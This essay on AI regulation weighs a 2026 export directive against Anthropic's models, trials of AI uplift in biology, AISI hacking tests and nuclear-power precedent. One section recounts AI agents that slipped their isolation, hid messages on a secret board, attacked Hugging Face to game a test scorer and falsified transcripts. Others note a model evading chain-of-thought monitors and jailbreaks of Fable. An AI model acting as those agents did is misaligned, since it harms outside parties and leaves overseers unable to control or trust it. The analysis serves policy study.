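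A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball himself estimates that anything AI can do at high cost now will cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to build today would cost $50 million next year and $5 million the year after. Rules for the biggest companies would therefore give society early warning of dangerous abilities and some time to prepare, but they wouldn't stop others from getting those abilities for long.

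### A government committed to deregulation

The Trump administration is a good test of Ball's prediction because it came to office wanting fewer rules for AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to test their models and report to the government, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Ball had wanted the order's reporting requirements for frontier developers to survive a repeal.

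In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned another Biden rule, which would have added the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns during training) to the list of controlled exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation".

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that enforced such laws. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and he singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department later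 joined a lawsuit against that law by Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The December order left room for some regulation. Trump wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure rule for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. He also said that the proposal to Congress should leave state laws on child safety alone. But by the start of June 2026, members of both parties in Congress had produced only a discussion draft, and Mythos had already alarmed officials.

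### The Department of War and Anthropic

Ball's example of a government seeking control over AI is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the department cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. It then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and made a similar agreement with OpenAI.

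A government may cancel a contract like any other customer, but declaring an American company a security risk after it refuses the government's terms is much closer to the behaviour that Ball fears. The dispute was about how the government could use AI, though, and neither a safety audit nor a rule for large developers would have settled that. To prevent such disputes, Congress would have to limit what the military may do with AI or how it may treat companies that refuse to help.

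### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed the order on showing models to the government before release. He said that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Musk denies having lobbied against the order. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the administration had reportedly considered making the reviews mandatory, but dropped the idea.

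Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* calls it "significantly pared-back", while Lennett calls the draft "nearly identical" to it. Both are partly right, because testing was voluntary in both versions but the government's time with a model fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to at most 30 in the final order. David Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could cooperate without delaying a release.

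*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Sacks understood that the order would apply only to a large advance in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version.

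A secret benchmark makes it harder for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government, but also for the public to check whether officials treat companies equally. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to use the testing to make companies change their products for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, approved of keeping the tests voluntary but shared Warner's worry about political punishment.

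Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises officials to create a mandatory licence or approval process for AI models. This only prevents officials from using that section to justify a licence. It doesn't forbid them to use another law, and a later clause preserves all the legal powers agencies already had. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

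### Withdrawing a model by letter

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees working in the United States. It could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off access for everyone.

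Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government had acted on a warning from Amazon, whose researchers believed they had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was mostly to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

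Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and Lutnick's letter didn't explain the government's concern in any detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said the government assesses the risks itself. Outsiders therefore had no good way to judge whether the danger justified the response.

The legal basis was also doubtful. In three published opinions, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including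 China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere.

The government's best legal argument may be that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this is enough. The export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct something like the source code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

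According to S&P Global, Kessler said that letters like this one don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The model-weights rule that the administration had abandoned would at least have been public, so companies could have read it before building their products.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. It did so at the White House's request, not under an export directive. On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones.

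These events are good evidence for Ball's prediction. An administration that had spent nearly seventeen months removing AI rules took a commercial model away from users worldwide. Three weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign an order for voluntary testing because he thought it might hinder the industry. Ball's essay was online by 20 May, so he made the prediction before the directive, though he already knew about the dispute with the Department of War.

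His worst fear did not come true, however. The government didn't keep the models for itself, and it lifted the controls within three weeks.

The directive is also a problem for Ball's preferred remedy, private regulators. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic had let the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spend thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. That cooperation didn't stop Lutnick from sending the letter. A private regulator's certificate wouldn't have stopped him either, unless Congress had also limited when officials may override it.

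### What the companies then asked for

Neither company wanted this to become the normal procedure. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

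A company may want a law like this because, like a written contract, it lets the company plan. If a model must pass a published test, the company can run the test itself before spending money on a launch. It can't plan for an official withdrawing the model after a telephone call from another company. Anthropic conceded fairly little by accepting a power to block releases, since the government had just shown that it would use one anyway. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could make its concerns clearer without a new law, by publishing a control that identifies the technical features it considers dangerous.

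On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord, which was again voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The outside auditors resemble Ball's private regulators, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and companies get no protection from lawsuits in return for signing. More importantly for someone who fears the state, voluntary promises by companies do not limit what officials may do, so the Commerce Secretary could send another letter like the one of 12 June.

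Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would define when the government may stop a model. Officials could order a halt only if there was an imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm would come from one of several listed causes. If Anthropic's account of the Fable jailbreak is accurate, the flaws it exposed fell far short of that standard, so the bill would not have justified the June directive. But the bill would protect companies only if it also prevented officials from using export law to order the same halt.

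### Whether early rules would have invited more control

An opponent of regulation can instead argue from the same events that any government role in vetting AI models makes a larger one easier, because the government acquires staff, tests and working relationships. The law firm Skadden thought that the voluntary framework of 2 June could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". Before Trump signed the order, a reader of Ball's essay had argued that reviewing models when no catastrophe had yet happened would invite the takeover by security agencies that Ball fears, and that a light check might become full control under a later president.

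When Trump signed the order, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would make reviews compulsory, and two advocacy groups also asked Congress for mandatory rules. Less than four weeks after Trump promised a voluntary system, OpenAI was delaying the public launch of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to. In announcing the model's limited release, OpenAI said it was working with the administration to develop the framework in Trump's order.

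But the order can't explain the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law and existing export regulations, and the agencies still had until about the start of August to design the voluntary framework. He could have sent the same letter if Trump had never signed the order. Hawley was not responding to the order either, since he introduced his bill for compulsory reviews in September 2025. Warner noted that the Senate Intelligence Committee had approved similar proposals for three years, and complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled".

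The events of 2026 therefore support Ball's prediction better than his recommendation. They involve one administration, which had already quarrelled with the company it restricted, and nobody can observe how the same officials would have acted if a law had already been in place. A narrow law might have given them a more moderate way to respond to Amazon's warning, such as a short investigation while the model stayed available. It might also have given them another power to use alongside the export controls. Much would depend on whether the law replaced their other powers over AI models or added to them.

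### How much protection a law would have to provide

A post about libertarians on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, supposes that government intervention raises the chance of controllable AI from 10 to 20 per cent, but that a government then uses the AI to set up a dictatorship in 75 per cent of those cases. The chance of a good outcome would therefore fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

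That counts against intervention for a libertarian who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction. But the calculation assumes that governments will stay out if nobody passes a law, which Ball denies.

Suppose instead that the government might intervene even without a law, with the results described above. A law would make its involvement certain, but might reduce the risk of dictatorship by limiting what officials can do. It would also raise the chance of controllable AI to 20 per cent.

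| Chance that the government intervenes without a law | Chance of a good outcome without a law | A law is better if it keeps the risk of dictatorship below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 5 per cent | 75 per cent |

Someone who believes that refusing rules keeps the government out should accept a law only if it lowers the risk of dictatorship by at least a third, from 75 per cent to 50 or less, while someone who is certain that the government will intervene should accept any law that lowers the risk at all. The numbers are invented, but the June directive is a reason to think that the true chance of intervention is closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. A law that raised the risk above 75 per cent, perhaps by giving officials expertise and access they would otherwise lack, would be worse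 than no law in all three cases.

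## Whether AI's dangers differ in kind from those of other technologies

A law limited to catastrophes should cover AI only if AI can cause one. People who want such a law usually compare AI with an engineered virus, while its opponents compare AI with cars, aircraft or ordinary software. Five questions help to decide which comparison is better, and each comes from one of the reasons for making exceptions:

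1. How large is the worst harm? Lawsuits and insurance stop working once nobody could pay for it.
2. Can people undo it? If they can't, a mistake may cost far more than a delay.
3. Does it spread by itself? A harm that stays in one place can't ruin everyone.
4. How few people could cause it? If thousands of people could, one of them probably will.
5. Would smaller accidents come first? The presumption against regulation relies on learning from them.

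| | Passenger aircraft | Nuclear power station | Engineered pathogen | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Hundreds of deaths in a crash, or thousands if hijackers use aircraft as weapons | Thousands of eventual deaths and a large evacuated area, as after Chernobyl | Tens of millions of deaths or more, since even natural influenza killed 50 million in 1918 | Disputed: estimates run from costly cyberattacks to extinction |
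| Can people undo it? | Airlines can ground the same type of aircraft within days | Operators can shut similar reactors, but contaminated land stays dangerous for decades | Nobody can recall a virus that is already circulating | A company can switch off a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Does it spread by itself? | No, the damage ends where the aircraft falls | Wind carries fallout, but fallout doesn't multiply | Yes, each patient can infect others | Not in ordinary use, though copying is cheap and agents have broken into other companies' computers |
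| How few people could cause it? | One pilot | A few operators or attackers, at a guarded site | Probably a small skilled team, and perhaps some novices | One user could misuse a model, though only a large company can build the best ones |
| Do smaller accidents come first? | Yes, and investigators study every crash | Usually, as at Three Mile Island in 1979 | Not reliably, because the first escape could start a pandemic | So far, but a system that hid its behaviour might give no warning |

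A worrying answer to just one of the five questions isn't enough to justify an exception. In 2015 a pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner, but the deaths ended with the crash, and many airlines changed their cockpit rules within days. For an engineered pathogen, all five answers are worrying.

The dangers of a frontier model depend on what people do with it. If it teaches a novice to make a pathogen, its worst harm is a pandemic, and it carries the same dangers as the pathogen itself. Whether anyone can undo a release depends on who holds the weights. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 in June 2026, but the developer of an open model gives up that power when it publishes the weights.

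The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap stays the same, an open model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

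The best direct evidence about biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

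Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but even that difference could have been due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is much better evidence than a written test, because someone who can answer a question about virology may not be able to keep cells alive. But they had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't show that AI made no difference.

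The researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Even a modest increase could matter when the harm is a pandemic. Suppose ten novices made a serious attempt at an attack and each had a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be a little under 10 per cent, and multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 would raise it to about 13 per cent. This example is hypothetical, and the trial did not measure anyone's ability to carry out an attack.

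The trial's tasks were easier in some ways than a real attacker's work would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. They were harder in that participants couldn't study them outside their sessions.

The models have also improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use, and that the 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was a major reason participants struggled, the trial's results understate what a novice could do now.

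The other possible obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the organisers had expected. But Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks that AI amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. If she is right, a trial with novices tests the wrong group, because the people to worry about are trained scientists.

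In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might help someone make a weapon (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). One case involved experiments on bird flu, which legitimate laboratories also carry out to prepare for pandemics. The cases are therefore poor evidence of an intended attack, but they show how hard it is to tell a dangerous user from a useful one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also points out that nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself.

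### What the companies' biological thresholds mean

AI companies publish judgements of their models' dangers in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon, which would normally require rare experts to develop.

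In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same judgement about Mythos 5 in June, but called the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rates Astra's biological and chemical risk as "High", below its top level, according to Notebookcheck.

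CB-1 is consistent with the trial, in which AI barely helped novices. The later models are better, and treating a model as having an ability does not show that novices can use it to make a weapon. Anthropic can reasonably take precautions without proof that novices can do this, but a legislator who wants to know how many people could make a pathogen with AI still needs that proof, or at least a better trial.

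Outsiders also have trouble checking these judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 and found that Anthropic relied on evaluations requiring a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, before Anthropic released Mythos 5 or 5.1.

The thresholds cover general-purpose models, but specialised ones may matter too. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI to design 16 viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that fairly small models can do such work. These viruses don't infect people, but a law that applied only to the most expensive models, or to the richest companies, could miss this kind of tool.

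### Breaking into a simulated company

The evidence about hacking is stronger, and much of it comes from testers who don't sell the models. AISI builds imitation company networks and asks models to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did better in May.

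The Last Ones had no defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but on 1 December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had.

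| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed attempt, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168 |

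Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports the number of attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the times and costs. The testers gave the models only a goal, and the models did original security research to reach it.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, however, and no human security team was watching the network. The network was small, lacked one of the usual Windows protections, and contained a mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected company. The centre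 also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because it expects the models can do more than it saw.

The speed of improvement matters as much as the score. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could manage was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means growing nearly sixfold in a year. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the models it debated could be long out of date by the time the law passes.

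### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had called Astra dangerous three months before AISI published its result. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

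OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra is the first model to meet this standard. When experts tested it, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. The Zero Energy result comes close to meeting the second condition, so an outside test now supports OpenAI's claim about the model's abilities.

No such test supports OpenAI's claim that it has made Astra safe enough to release. Two days after announcing the "Critical" rating, OpenAI released the model but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The rating therefore means that OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, but it can still release the model. OpenAI writes the standard, runs most of the tests, judges its own safeguards and earns money from the release.

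Even a high refusal rate leaves some risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, including automatic filters, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack.

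Judged by the five questions, hacking is most worrying because it takes so few people. Someone with an unprotected copy of GPT-6.2 Astra might do for a few hundred dollars what used to require a skilled team. Hacking is less worrying than a biological virus because victims can usually repair their computers, and defenders can get the models first, as they did with Mythos. The case for testing the models and delaying their release while defenders prepare is therefore clearer than the case for a permanent ban.

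### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as another test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. In May and June, while OpenAI was training the model, agents that the company had meant to keep apart found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

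A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and continued testing. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

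Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned each other tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

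The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly expected it to check how they had got them as well. So they attacked another company to get information that was no use to them. Some identified the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

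Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the episode shows that AI systems can take serious unauthorised action, and can do it together. A badly designed test and a strong tendency to keep trying were enough to cause it, without any desire for power or survival. This makes the problem more ordinary than many people had feared, and perhaps easier to fix, but similar accidents could happen wherever companies give agents difficult tasks.

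Opponents of controls can point out that people noticed the attack, the damage was limited, and OpenAI published what went wrong. OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected. In later tests, the instructions and software that it uses for the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not monitored the models' reasoning during the original tests. It says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved that system with hindsight, so the July version might not have done so. On this account, the company left out precautions that it used elsewhere and now has every reason to apply them.

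Supporters of controls can reply that OpenAI noticed very late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also taken control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI didn't stop the attack, either. METR says that the activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and doesn't know why so many ended then. Calling the incident "contained" therefore overstates OpenAI's control over its agents, though the word fairly describes the damage.

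METR's investigation is the best outside check on the company's account, though a limited one. The investigators took no payment, but they worked with records that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. That is a bad sign for the fifth question, because people can learn from an accident only if they have an accurate record of it.

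AISI had an accident in one of its own hacking tests, when agents with internet access acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests, limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work around the start of October. This is how learning from small accidents is meant to work. But because testing can itself cause harm, a law requiring outside tests would create some risk, and would have to set security standards for the testers too.

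### From these results to extinction

None of these tests estimates the probability that AI will kill everyone. Scott Alexander's forecast of 33 per cent and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 5 per cent both came years before AISI built Zero Energy. To cause extinction by itself, an AI system would have to act against its operators' wishes, gain resources outside their control, prevent people from stopping it, and have some means of killing everyone. The July agents acted against their operators' wishes and held resources outside their control for a few days, but they did not show that they could prevent people from stopping them or that they had a means of killing everyone.

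There is some evidence about the third. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It found that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes escaped OpenAI's monitors in tests that encouraged it to avoid detection. Because it was acting under instruction, the tests measured its ability to evade monitoring, not its inclination to do so.

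How much the evidence should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on their initial estimate. Suppose an incident like the one in July is twice as likely if AI will eventually cause a disaster as it is if AI won't. Someone who had put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent should raise it to about 2 per cent, and someone who had put it at 33 per cent should raise it to about 50 per cent. They would still disagree widely, though neither would be reasoning badly. If the incident was equally likely either way, because any company might run one careless test, neither should change their estimate.

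A catastrophe short of extinction needs fewer steps, because a person can supply the motive and much of the planning. Trials and hacking tests can therefore support an exception to deregulation based on the risk of misuse, while the case based on an AI takeover still depends mainly on forecasts.

### Evidence that should change someone's mind

A sceptic should take AI's biological danger more seriously if a larger trial found that current models greatly improved novices' success. Such a trial is possible. It would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. For hacking, the equivalent evidence would be a model repeatedly breaking into a realistic network while a competent security team tried to stop it. For loss of control, it would be a serious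 incident with all the normal safeguards switched on, or agents that kept going after their operators tried to shut them down.

Supporters of controls should worry less if the larger trial found no benefit from current models, if well-run security teams kept defeating AI attackers, or if models became less likely to exceed their instructions as they grew more capable. OpenAI has reported a result of this last kind. It built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, giving models a chance to break into the surrounding systems when they should have been doing a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

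This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, soon after training Astra to respect the same limits. Outside testers quoted by Notebookcheck describe a simulation in which Astra went beyond its task, invented false identities and tried to win developers' trust so that they would accept malicious code. Good results would be much more persuasive if outsiders obtained them from several companies' models over several years.

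Some supporters would not find even that persuasive, because they fear an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Until then, they would expect it to behave just as a safe system would. To change their minds, researchers would need a reliable way to find out a model's aims without depending on what it does or writes. OpenAI says its results with Astra make developing such methods more important.

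## Whether exceptions spread: nuclear power and recombinant DNA

Evidence that a technology is safer than people feared makes little difference if nobody then removes the controls on it. Many supporters of deregulation expect officials to keep adding to an exception whatever the evidence shows, and those who believe regulation tightens or loosens in all areas together expect the exception to bring stricter rules for everything else too. Their usual example is nuclear power. Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is a counterexample. The US government adopted strict rules for it in 1976 and relaxed most of them within about four years.

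### How the United States regulated reactors

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave the regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. Utilities often began building before they had finished the design, and regulators could demand changes at any time. Moving a pipe after workers have poured the concrete costs far more than moving it on a drawing. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC imposed new requirements on finished and half-built plants.

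The rules also limit radiation doses to 5 rem a year for a nuclear worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis gives about 0.77 rem. For fifty years plants also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which meant going below the limits wherever that was practical. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

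Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, gives the NRC's example of a reasonable price for reducing radiation exposure, which is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person). At that price, extra shielding that costs $1 million is worth installing if it spares workers 500 person-rem over its lifetime, at $2,000 each, but not if it spares them only 50, at $20,000 each. Used this way, ALARA is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Thierer recommends.

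The American Nuclear Society complains that in practice plants minimise doses without weighing the cost. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the NRC, compares ALARA to a second speed limit that tells drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect people.

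The engineer Jack Devanney goes further in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, arguing that regulation of this kind removes any price advantage nuclear power might have. If coal power costs 6 cents a unit and nuclear power costs 4, an official can require another 2 cents of safety spending and still call it reasonable. If an invention then makes reactors cheaper, officials can require more spending on safety.

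This overstates what ALARA requires, though the temptation it describes is real. The legal definition calls for weighing the cost of an improvement against its benefit to health, not against the price of coal. ALARA also concerns radiation doses, while much of a reactor's expense comes from other rules, such as those on backup cooling and component quality. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) reports the NRC's estimate that its plan to drop ALARA, together with related changes, would save the industry $9.53 million a year. That is about $100,000 for each of the country's 94 or so reactors, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

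Reason takes the small figure as proof that the NRC has changed very little. That may be right, but existing plants have already paid for their walls and shielding. Nieh expects most of the benefit to go to companies designing new reactors, and the estimate contains little information about them.

### What made reactors expensive

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office compared what utilities expected their reactors to cost with what they paid, in 2006 dollars and without interest.

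| Construction began | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulators for nearly all of this in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He calculated that the time needed to build a plant rose from 7 years in 1971 to 12 years in 1980, which roughly doubled its final cost, and that new requirements for materials and labour doubled it again. He wrote that during the 1970s the steel needed for a plant of the same output rose by 41 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent.

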